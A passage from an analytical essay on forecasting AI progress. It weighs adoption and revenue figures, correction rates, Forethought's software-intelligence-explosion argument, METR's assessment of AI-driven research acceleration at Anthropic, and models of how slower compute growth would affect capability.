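| The same firms, weighted by employment | AI in any business function | 32% |
| US individuals, November 2025 | Generative AI for work | 41% |
| Goldman Sachs programme alumni, August 2026 | Any AI | 86% |

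Only 15% of the firms in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated AI into their core operations, and of these figures, that one comes closest to measuring AI as a regular part of a job. The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports that 73% of the owners who used AI used free tools or spent less than $100 a month. Most of the 86% are therefore weak evidence that anyone relies on AI for important work.

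Sceptics of adoption figures object that firms are slow to use AI for reasons unrelated to what it can do, and the differences between firms support them. Any firm can buy the same models, but in the October figures reported in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026), 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with 23.8% of those with 20 to 49. Part of this gap exists because a large firm has more departments where someone might use AI. But in the Goldman Sachs survey, rural owners were also less likely than others to use AI for managing customer relationships (16% against 28%), and a lack of technical expertise held back deeper integration. Habit and the cost of connecting AI to old software probably matter too, and a hospital may have to wait for regulators to approve a system that already works.

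AI can keep improving even when adoption appears to fall. In September 2025, Apollo Global Management published a chart of Census data that seemed to show AI use falling among large companies, but the longest time horizon on record more than doubled early the next year.

Firms' plans are more useful for predicting adoption. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% of firms at the start of 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and use had matched that by the end of June. Around the end of 2025, firms' answers implied that 22% would be using it within six months. Use stayed between 17% and 20% until early May, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Since it was 24.6% in early October, it probably passed 22% over the summer, roughly on schedule. Plans therefore lead use by about half a year, but they predict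 how customers will behave and give no direct information about future models.

Data on AI use are more informative when broken down by type of work. Software developers were among the first to adopt AI, and the Census working paper found much higher use in knowledge-intensive sectors. In the Goldman Sachs survey, the share of AI users who applied it to financial analysis and business planning rose from 18% in 2024 to 42% in 2026, while the share who used it to write marketing content fell from 74% to 65%. If use creates training data, AI developers should now be getting far more of it from financial work than they did two years ago. But 86% of the owners who used AI relied on standalone chatbots, and a chatbot's developer may never learn whether a business plan worked.

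### What revenue can and cannot show

Revenue is harder to inflate than a count of users, because customers have to pay. The AI Futures Project found that the leading AI company's annualised revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). As a formula:

revenue = R × 10^((ECI − E)/15)

Here R is the revenue when the index was at E. A gain of five points slightly more than doubles revenue. According to Epoch AI, the index is rising by 14 points a year, which implies 8.6-fold annual revenue growth. Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the AI Futures Project expects this to slow and uses a current rate of five- to sevenfold. If the formula were used to infer capability from revenue, sixfold growth would imply that capability was rising by less than 12 points a year, even though revenue growth might have slowed only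 because customers were short of money.

The ratio is also weak evidence that revenue and capability are linked, because any two quantities that grow steadily over the same years will have a roughly constant ratio of this kind. Revenue should usually follow capability, since customers pay for models that already exist. It might still affect later models by leading investors to fund more chips.

The AI Futures Project acknowledges that the ratio leaves out factors such as profit margins and the share of computing power used to serve customers. It gives more weight to how much AI speeds up programmers at AI companies, partly because it has a clearer idea of how large a speed-up would mean that AI could replace those programmers.

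Price cuts can raise revenue without any change in capability. CFA UK's *The State of the AI Economy* summarises research by Exponential View in which each 10% cut in token prices raised usage by 12% to 18%, which would raise revenue by 1% to 6%. If customers responded to bigger cuts in the same way, halving the price would raise revenue by 5% to 49%. At the top of that range, the formula would show a gain of 2.6 index points, more than two months of normal progress, even though the model hadn't changed. One reader of the AI Futures Project update points out that competition between several companies with equally good models could also push their revenue down while capability kept rising.

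Resale inflates industry-wide revenue totals. Suppose a programmer pays $20 a month for a coding tool, and the toolmaker pays $15 of that to a model developer. The two companies report $35 of revenue, although the customer spent only $20. The AI Futures Project avoids this double counting by using a single model developer's revenue. But if the toolmaker used investors' money to buy $30 worth of model use for that customer, the developer's revenue would partly reflect the investors' hopes. Another reader suspects that supplier financing is inflating AI revenue in 2026, but gives no figures. Renewals at full price would be better evidence than revenue growth, if companies published them.

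### How much of the work people correct

The share of AI's work that people accept without correction could give earlier warning than the number of users. Suppose a firm's bookkeepers correct 20% of a model's entries in January and 5% in June. The firm counts as one user in both months and may pay the same bill, but by June it is much closer to letting the model work unchecked. Corrections would fall before adoption or staffing changed. They would also give the developer training data for the next version.

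Acceptance rates can mislead, though. Cursor's Tab model raised its rate largely by suggesting less, and Composer could have raised its own by asking questions instead of editing. Forecasters need to know how much work the model attempted and, preferably, how hard it was. They should also check whether the work is kept, not just whether someone accepted it at first, since developers in METR's study misjudged how much AI was helping them.

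Most of these records are private, and Cursor published only percentage changes, without the underlying rates. Programming is again the exception, because anyone can see which of an agent's pull requests the maintainers of a public project accept and what they change before accepting them. The volume of such work is large. METR reported in February 2026 that Claude Code was writing about 4% of all commits on GitHub. Law would be much harder to follow even if firms shared their records, because a lawyer's edits to a draft contract could reach the developer within hours, but a badly worded clause might not cause a dispute for years.

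## The view that software improvement will outrun chips and data

Today's models need far more examples of a legal task than a trainee lawyer does, so it matters a great deal that law firms keep their records private. Forethought argues that models won't always need so many. If AI became good enough at AI research, it could find a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. Developers could then collect the data for most jobs in a few months.

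Forethought expects three phases. In the first, developers scale up current methods until AI matches people at AI research, meaning that a company would make about as much progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. Because AIs and people have different strengths, the two together might make ten times as much progress as the people alone. In the second phase, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion, research would speed up as better AI found better methods for making AI, while the stock of chips in data centres grew slowly by comparison. AI would learn thousands of particular jobs only in the third phase.

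The explosion wouldn't depend on growing datasets, because better methods need less data to reach the same capability, and researchers can test any number of them on the same data. A forecaster who watched only the trade in training data might therefore not notice it happening.

### What carries over to new jobs

Skills learned in one field often carry over poorly to another, so a model that excelled at AI research might still be useless in a hospital. Forethought accepts that this is true of trained models, but not of the methods used to train them. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but DeepMind's AlphaZero learned both games with the same method. The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was built for text but also works for images, audio and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, but people now use it to learn string theory.

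These examples are good evidence that a learning method can work in many fields, but weaker evidence that it will need little data in each. AlphaZero played millions of games against itself, which it could do only because a computer can apply the rules and determine who won. No one can simulate millions of tax disputes that way. Human learning is the only one of Forethought's examples that is general and also needs little data.

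Forethought proposes developing such a method on some digital tasks and testing it on very different ones. A method developed on code and mathematics might have to learn World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and an old government computer system. If it coped with all three, it would probably cope with real jobs too. This is a fair answer to Reed's doubt that developers could recognise a good learning method without a varied set of real problems.

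The method might not involve training from scratch. Models already learn from material in their prompts without any change to their parameters, and they need far fewer examples than they do in training. AI could also turn a small amount of real data into a large amount of practice material. Forethought is less sure about training from scratch, because it is unclear how much the sample efficiency of language models has improved over time. Forecasters therefore have no past trend to extend for the quantity that matters most to the argument.

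Developers would still need access to firms' records. Forethought suggests that they could pay a firm more than its expected future profits, or train a separate copy of the AI that only that firm could use. It guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of the explosion, because firms that withheld their records would lose business to rivals that shared them. Courts and public hospitals face much less of that pressure. Forethought also grants that staff may resist and that firms may not trust the AI company to honor the deal.

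### Two costs, and whether they stop the acceleration

Forethought concedes that data will get harder to improve once AI is better than the best people. Developers now improve their data largely by drawing on human skill. OpenAI, for example, has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models for training. An AI that was better than any banker would have to create its own examples, perhaps by thinking about a problem for a long time and then training its successor to reach the same answer quickly. Forethought thinks this is feasible because setting a hard problem and checking the answer is easier than solving it. It adds that data in many fields have been getting close to the best human level for a while. If progress in those fields hasn't slowed, passing that level will probably slow it only a little.

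New inventions create another problem. Models learned about the Transformer from millions of posts, tutorials and programs that use it. A method that an AI invented last month would have no such literature. The AI could write a paper about it, but a model that needs many examples wouldn't learn much from one paper. The AI would have to generate many varied examples, which would take compute, and models often learn less from generated examples than from human writing. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax". An AI that had matched people on the old methods could fall behind them again on the new ones.

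Forethought would be surprised if the two obstacles together made the explosion take more than twice as long. It also argues that they wouldn't stop progress from accelerating, because they make every step harder by about the same amount, so if each step would have been quicker than the last without them, it still would be.

A simple model shows what this depends on. Forecasters of an intelligence explosion use a parameter r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so that doubling their efficiency lets twice as many of them run. Each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last, but twice as many AIs supply it, so:

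time for next doubling = time for last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

Progress accelerates if r is above 1. The table uses r = 1.6 and a first doubling time of 12 months, both chosen only for illustration.

| Months needed for each doubling | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra costs | 12 | 9.3 | 7.1 | 5.5 |
| Every doubling after the first takes 50% longer | 12 | 13.9 | 10.7 | 8.3 |
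| The extra cost compounds by 50% each time | 12 | 13.9 | 16.1 | 18.6 |
| r is 0.8 instead of 1.6 | 12 | 14.3 | 17.0 | 20.2 |

The second row supports Forethought's view because the costs interrupt the acceleration once, and then it resumes. A forecaster who saw the second doubling take longer than the first could easily make the mistake of thinking the explosion had ended.

In the third row the acceleration never resumes. The tax might compound like this if each new method had less in common with anything people have written about. The Transformer's first successor would probably share a lot with it, but the fifth might share very little. Better learning methods would counteract this, since an AI that learned as efficiently as a person could master a new technique from a few papers. But Forethought doesn't expect AI to learn that efficiently until late in the explosion, so the tax would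 apply for most of it. The tax could stay constant, but Forethought gives little evidence that it would.

### Chips and unrecorded facts

Forethought itself raises the possibility in the last row. Some new methods show their value only in large training runs, so software might improve half as fast if training compute stopped growing. That would halve r, which Forethought says "could very plausibly block a software intelligence explosion". Because its article is about data, Forethought reasonably classes this as a shortage of compute, but the possibility is a strong reason to keep watching chips.

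Chips also limit how many experiments researchers can run. An AI might propose a thousand experiments in an afternoon, but each needs chips, and the large ones need many for weeks. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) also say compute could dampen the acceleration, though they think at least some speed-up is plausible.

Depue, who sees data collection as the limit on progress, replies that gains in data efficiency are unpredictable and can't supply facts that nobody recorded. His first point is a good reason not to put a date on Forethought's scenario. The second is true, but it matters less if AI can learn on the job. A new bookkeeper also has to ask which clients pay late. Forethought expects AI to learn highly specific roles by shadowing the people who do them. The remaining dispute is over how much someone has to record, and a few months of shadowing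 would be a far smaller obstacle than the archive Depue has in mind.

### Measuring how much of the research AI does

People who hold Forethought's view would look for signs of automation in AI research before any other occupation. AI companies have complete access to that work, so they can see where their models fail and make training data to address those failures. A lack of data could still delay the automation of AI research. Skills learned through reinforcement learning seem to transfer only slightly to other tasks, so developers may need practice tasks for most parts of a researcher's job. Orders for such tasks, or for recordings of researchers' screens, would be an early sign of this automation.

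Chan and colleagues proposed a set of measures in March 2026 and treated tests of research skills as leading indicators of automation. They note that most tests cover software engineering and leave out choosing which ideas to pursue. In one early experiment they cite, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts.

Their other measures concern what happens inside companies. Researchers could log how they spend their time, and a move from writing code to checking it would suggest that AI had taken over the writing. Companies could list what they let AI systems do without asking permission, and report how they split their research budget between capital, such as computers, and people. The share going to capital would rise if AI replaced researchers, but also if a company bought more chips. Chan and colleagues therefore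 recommend using the measures together. Outsiders can estimate only a few of them from public sources, mainly the number of researchers and how companies divide their compute.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggests watching the price of compute. If software improved quickly, each chip would do more useful work and developers would pay more to rent one. Rising demand from ordinary customers also raises the price, so we can't tell from the price alone which is responsible. Public contests are another source of evidence. METR's *Notes* include a study of the NanoGPT speedrun, in which people and AI agents compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR sorted the improvements by who made them.

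Anthropic has published more figures of this kind than most companies, and they show how much the answer depends on the measure. In the second quarter of 2026, its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that coding agents alone must therefore have more than doubled the output of its researchers, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. If research output were proportional to the cube root of the amount of code, eight times the code would double output. Under the previous section's formula for code and human review, the same increase in code would raise output by only 26% unless people also reviewed more. Kwa's argument is probably the stronger one, because researchers would have little reason to produce so much code if it helped so little. But he assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. According to The Decoder, Anthropic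 says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that Claude's code was somewhat worse than its staff's in late 2025.

Surveys of staff are even weaker evidence. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic employees was that Claude Mythos Preview had raised their output fourfold, which Anthropic considered a little high. By October, informal polls of people using its best internal model put the increase at about 12 times, according to The Indian Express. METR gave those polls very little weight, and had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and for counting a missing answer as a "no" (METR, 2026). Even if the employees' estimates were right, the company couldn't progress 12 times as fast while its staff had to wait for the same experiments to finish.

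Anthropic also rates how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The company's September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development put the share at under 1% in February and 26% in August. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Todd extrapolated the series and got Claude leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027. The index is more relevant to Forethought's argument than a coding test is, but it doesn't measure how fast the research is progressing, and the work Claude leads may be the least important part. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said METR had found that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

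### METR's study inside Anthropic

METR has the best outside evidence on the speed of software improvement. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews, and METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment. Its staff also saw results for unreleased Anthropic models, including three that finished training between July and October.

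METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true speed-up were 1.3-fold or 3-fold. The main public evidence is a 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's version of the ECI, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval doesn't cover all the uncertainty. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Infobae adds that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid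 slowdown calls*, write that the speed-up might also be confined to tasks that a computer can grade, and mention some disagreement among METR's staff.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace has doubled, this implies that Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR stressed that the share was very uncertain and that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Changes in method can have effects this large. Epoch AI found that separate trends for reasoning models and older models fitted the public data best, and that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. People invented reasoning models without much help from AI. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, before these models appeared, so they may account for some of the acceleration, but they arrived too early to be a good explanation for a change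 in October 2025.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. That helps Forethought's case, but the software improvements may still have depended on more chips. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, while the explosion Forethought describes would have to continue with a nearly fixed supply of compute. METR saw no sign that compute, data or a shortage of new ideas would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

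A doubling of the pace also doesn't show that progress is self-reinforcing. If AI's help stayed at its present level, Anthropic would keep making as much progress each year as it used to make in two. If better models kept raising the pace, it might make two years' worth of progress in the first year, four in the second and eight in the third. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The evidence so far is a single change of pace, which fits both paths. Another year of index scores, including those of unreleased models, would do much to show which path progress is following.

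Few outsiders could do that analysis. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR received Anthropic's records of data efficiency, a quantity for which Forethought could find no clear trend. McCandlish said that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

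Cotra explains that Anthropic meets a threshold in its safety policy when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version had a central estimate just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the public version understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models Anthropic had in July had already crossed the threshold.

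In the documents that accompany its models, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more for Claude Opus 5.5 in September and at 1.7 for Haiku 5.5. On 9 November it wrote in the document for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model didn't meet the threshold, though Anthropic was unsure. A day later it told investors that the company itself had met it. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the second is based on the models Anthropic expects to build and on its overall rate of progress. Investors were therefore given a forecast by the company that has the most data and also has shares to sell.

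## Does capability slow when growth in compute slows?

Forethought's software explosion would continue on a nearly fixed stock of chips. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes instead that better methods come from experiments, which need chips. In its model, growth in time horizons is proportional to growth in the compute a developer spends on research. If the model is right, forecasters should expect slower progress when growth in the chip supply slows, even in fields with plenty of data.

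### From research compute to time horizons

The model divides research compute into training compute, C, which is used for final training runs, and experimental compute, E, which is used to try out methods. The time horizon, H, depends only on A × C, where A is the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling A has the same effect on H as doubling C.

For algorithms, Whitfill and colleagues borrow an equation that economists use for research:

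yearly improvement in A = constant × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β sets how much harder new ideas are to find as algorithms get better. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth of A = constant × E^λ / A^β

The growth rate of algorithms falls when A^β grows faster than E^λ and rises when A^β grows more slowly. The growth rate settles when the two grow at the same rate, which happens when algorithms grow at λ/β times the rate of experimental compute. With compute growing as fast as it has been, settling takes only months.

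Let ε be the percentage by which the horizon rises when A × C rises by 1%. Then:

growth of H = ε × (growth of C + λ/β × growth of E)

If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of research compute, R, they both grow at the same rate as R:

growth of H = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R

These growth rates are logarithmic, so fivefold growth a year is ln 5, or 1.61, and 2.5-fold growth is 0.92. Horizons and research compute both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, which in this model requires a constant ε. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at 0.454, so ten times the training compute, with the same algorithms, would multiply the horizon by 2.8.

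Suppose horizons double every four months while research compute grows fivefold a year, and compute growth then falls to 2.5-fold a year, the recent rate for chip sales. If horizon growth slowed in proportion, its exponential rate would fall to 57% of the old rate (ln 2.5 / ln 5), and horizons would double about every seven months. Over two years, they would grow about 11-fold instead of 64-fold.

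The model's most contestable assumption is that only experimental compute improves algorithms. Its equation has no term for researchers, human or AI. The model therefore rules out a software explosion by assumption, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge, so it can't be used as evidence against one.

In an appendix, they add human researchers, using an estimate that labour makes up about two-thirds of the input to research. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. Adding researchers makes little difference because OpenAI's staff has been growing only 1.6-fold a year and training compute still raises the horizon directly. In the example above, the doubling time would lengthen to 6.4 months.

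AI systems that do research could reverse this result. If they made the research workforce grow tenfold a year from the moment compute growth slowed, the same formula would give a doubling time of 3.6 months, shorter than before the slowdown. But in the formula, extra researchers can make up for missing experiments fairly easily, and Forethought and its critics disagree about whether they can in practice.

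### One test and a forecast

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Each family comes in several sizes that share nearly the same training methods, so A is roughly fixed. The logarithm of the horizon should then rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope for both families.

Whitfill and colleagues had 30 data points, each for one model on one benchmark. When each combination of model family and benchmark had its own starting level, a single slope explained most of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906). The trend flattened somewhat for the largest models, likely in part because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less data per parameter. Whitfill and colleagues then used the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues to calculate the least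 compute that could have reached each model's loss. With those figures, the R² rose to 0.949.

This is reasonable evidence for a constant ε, though many of the horizons were inferred from benchmark scores, and Llama's were measured less carefully than METR normally would. But the test deliberately holds algorithms fixed, so it can't show what makes them improve. The historical record can't settle that either, because horizons and compute would both have grown steadily even if algorithms had improved at a steady rate for reasons unrelated to compute.

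Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending, reported in September 2025, in which growth continues at about its historical rate until 2028 and then slows. Their model predicts that AI will reach a one-month time horizon at 50% success in 2033, compared with 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. More distant milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows. If extra compute also brings diminishing returns, which would explain the flattening, even a one-week horizon would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

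OpenAI's compute plans have grown since then, which should postpone the slowdown. Horizons have also grown faster than the trend behind the 2029 date. In February 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, less than four doublings short of a 160-hour working month. Models would reach that length around the middle of 2027 if horizons double every four months, and in 2028 if they double every seven. The estimate is noisy, but models could well reach that milestone before the projected slowdown has much effect. The forecast is more relevant to horizons of many months and to higher success rates.

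### Faster progress while chip growth slowed

The clearest objection is that capability began to rise faster just as growth in chip sales slowed from its 2023 peak. According to Epoch AI, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 6 points a year for models without reasoning training, and by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. On the older trend, a model with the score of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, would not have appeared until 2029.

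The speed-up appears in several measures, but its start date is uncertain. Ho and colleagues used a program to find the date and got April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. They estimated that progress was 1.95 times as fast afterwards. When they ran the program on simulated data with no acceleration, it still reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI also got April 2024 for the ECI, but October 2024 for METR's time horizons.

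OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Earlier generations of GPT had each used around 100 times as much as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue that pattern. Yet GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI, while GPT-4.5, released less than six months earlier, scored 137.6.

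GPT-4.5 used about ten times the pre-training compute of GPT-4, and tmychow found in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* that it did at least as well as expected from the Llama 3 models. Scaling had not failed, but developers had found cheaper ways to improve a model. Epoch AI estimates that a model given reasoning training can match the performance of one without it using about a tenth of the pre-training. As an illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of reasoning training could do as well as $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of the older kind of post-training, the stage that follows pre-training.

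Most of the leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including OpenAI's o3, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Ho and colleagues estimate that tripling training compute adds about 0.18 units to capability on their scale. On that scale, o3 is 0.91 units above GPT-4, so extra training compute would explain only about a fifth of o3's gain.

Whitfill and colleagues' model is consistent with this if the rest came from experiments. Media reports collected by Epoch AI indicate that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, and the company probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. GPT-5 is therefore strong evidence against using the size of training runs as an indicator, but weaker evidence against using total research compute.

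Total research compute doesn't fit well either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on it in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. With chip performance per dollar improving 49% a year, the 2025 spending would buy about 2.7 times as many operations as the 2024 spending. Whitfill and colleagues found that OpenAI's horizons and research compute had historically grown at nearly the same rate, so horizons should have doubled about every eight months. From o1 to GPT-5, the doubling time was less than four months. The spending figures are rough and this compares only two models, but research compute could explain the gap only if the year's experiments were unusually productive.

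### What made progress faster

Reasoning training is the best-supported explanation. DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 on the same base as V3, which it had released less than a month earlier. Epoch AI scores V3 at 133.1 points and R1 at 139.7, a gain that would have taken about a year on the older trend. The 90% confidence intervals for the two scores don't overlap.

Part of that gain comes from letting the model write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, which uses more compute for each question. OpenAI's Pro versions give a finished reasoning model even more time to think, and from o3 to GPT-5.5 they scored between 0.3 and 3 points above the ordinary versions. Three points is about two and a half months of progress at the current rate, so longer thinking alone probably can't explain a trend that has lasted two years. Longer thinking still affects forecasts, because someone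 has to pay for the extra compute every time the model is used.

Epoch AI could not separate the effects of longer thinking from those of greater use of reinforcement learning (RL), because both arrived within a few months of each other. Progress sped up on three of its measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics, but the fourth, based on a test called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated their RL training on tasks like that. This pattern would be expected if practice tasks, a form of data, determined where progress sped up. But WeirdML had only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, too little to rule out an acceleration.

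Developers have also devoted a larger share of their chips to training, which helped training compute grow fivefold a year while chip sales grew 2.5-fold. At those rates, a developer that used 10% of its chips for a training run would need 80% three years later, unless it trained for longer. This explains how the largest runs kept growing, but not why progress sped up, since many of the best models used far less compute than the largest runs.

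The delay between buying chips and releasing a model could partly explain the mismatch in dates. Chips from the 2023 rush probably helped develop the models of 2024 and 2025. By the same reasoning, the slower sales growth since 2024 should eventually slow progress. With a delay of one or two years, the slowdown should have appeared by the first half of 2026, yet Claude Fable 5 was half a point above the 14-point trend in June.

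The slowdown in chip sales has barely affected the leading developers, because the total stock of chips kept growing quickly and OpenAI's share of it rose in 2025. The slowdown is therefore a poor test of whether capability would improve more slowly if these developers' compute grew more slowly.

The boost from reasoning training may not last. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase compute for this training tenfold every four months. This was cheap at first because reasoning training made up about 1% of the total budget. At that pace, $2 million in spending would become $2 billion after a year, and each further increase would require a much larger total budget. Epoch therefore expected the rapid growth to end within about a year and GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. An estimate of GPT-6 Astra's training compute would test the prediction about GPT-6.

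Large training runs may already have become more important again. Claude Mythos Preview made about six months' worth of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Todd thinks this jump may have been a fluke or the result of an unusually large increase in training compute. The model's price, about five times that of its predecessor, suggests that it is about five times as large. If size caused the jump, Anthropic got those gains early and can repeat them only with an equally large increase in compute. However, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's later acceleration.

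### How fast algorithms improve

The effect of a compute slowdown on capability depends on how fast algorithms would improve without extra chips. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability.

Ho and colleagues first used three Llama families to estimate how much capability rises with training compute when the methods stay the same. They then attributed the rest of the improvement in leading models to better algorithms. By this estimate, better algorithms raised capability by about 0.3 units a year, a little over half the total increase. This is equivalent to reaching the same capability each year with about a sixth of the compute needed the year before. The estimate is very uncertain, with results ranging from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

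The estimate from Llama 3.1 alone was about 20-fold, because its larger versions gained less from their extra compute than the larger versions in older families did. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of that result but had no strong reason to exclude it. Whitfill and colleagues' slope also rests partly on Llama 3.1. Converting Ho and colleagues' figures into horizons gives an ε of 0.44 for Llama 3.1, close to Whitfill and colleagues' 0.454, but 0.62 for the three families together. A higher ε would mean that training compute matters more and algorithms have improved less.

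An informal analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 found much higher figures, 16- to 60-fold a year. It tracked the least compute that any developer had used to reach a given score. This measures how quickly others catch up to the frontier. Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because a small model can be trained on a larger model's answers. Later models may also be more closely tuned to the benchmarks, and reasoning models need less training partly because they use more compute to answer.

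The table shows what each estimate would imply for the earlier example, in which compute growth falls from fivefold to 2.5-fold and the doubling time starts at four months. It assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate despite the slowdown.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | New doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 2.5-fold | 5.5 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5-fold | 5.3 months |
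| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 5.0 months |
| Catching up, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold | 4.6 to 4.8 months |

If algorithmic progress slows in step with compute growth, the doubling time is seven months under either estimate. Which estimate is right matters less than whether algorithmic progress depends on compute. Whitfill and colleagues' own estimate has a 95% confidence interval of about 2- to 37-fold, but across that range the doubling time varies only from 4.6 to 5.7 months.

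Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give a separate reason to expect such a dependence. They tried to explain the 22,000-fold total gain estimated in the table's first row. When they removed recent improvements from small language models, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Several improvements together also produced a gain of only 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold gain that their separate effects implied.

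Most of the missing gain seems to appear only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer with the LSTM, an older network design that reads text one token at a time. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. They estimate that the gap was about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 models. The Transformer's advantage grew with compute, although its design stayed the same.

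This can make algorithms seem to improve when nobody has invented anything. Suppose developers had adopted the Transformer in 2017 and then only trained larger models. Their models would have become more efficient every year relative to an LSTM trained with the same compute, but no more efficient relative to the original Transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes whose benefits grow with compute. These were the switch to the Transformer and the better balance between model size and data that Hoffmann and colleagues introduced with Chinchilla. If compute had grown more slowly, developers would have gained less from both changes, even if they had run just as many experiments.

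That supports Whitfill and colleagues' conclusion by a different route, but it requires a very long extrapolation. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Chinchilla had more than 2,000 times as many. The analysis also stops in 2023, before reasoning training, which let GPT-5 outperform GPT-4.5 with less training compute. Nobody has shown whether the benefit of reasoning training grows with scale in the same way. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, doesn't address this question because it treats algorithmic progress as a single multiplier on compute. Epoch lists this simplification as one of the model's limitations, along with the omission of data constraints.

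### A slowdown long enough to measure

Testing this would require a leading developer to expand its research compute much more slowly for about two years while still looking for better methods. Suppose growth fell from fivefold to 2.5-fold a year, counting both training and experiments. If algorithmic progress depends on compute as Whitfill and colleagues assume, the developer's ECI gains should fall from 14 points a year to about 8. If algorithms kept improving sixfold a year regardless, the gains should fall only to about 11. If AI researchers made up for the slower growth in compute, as Forethought expects, the gains would stay at 14 or rise.

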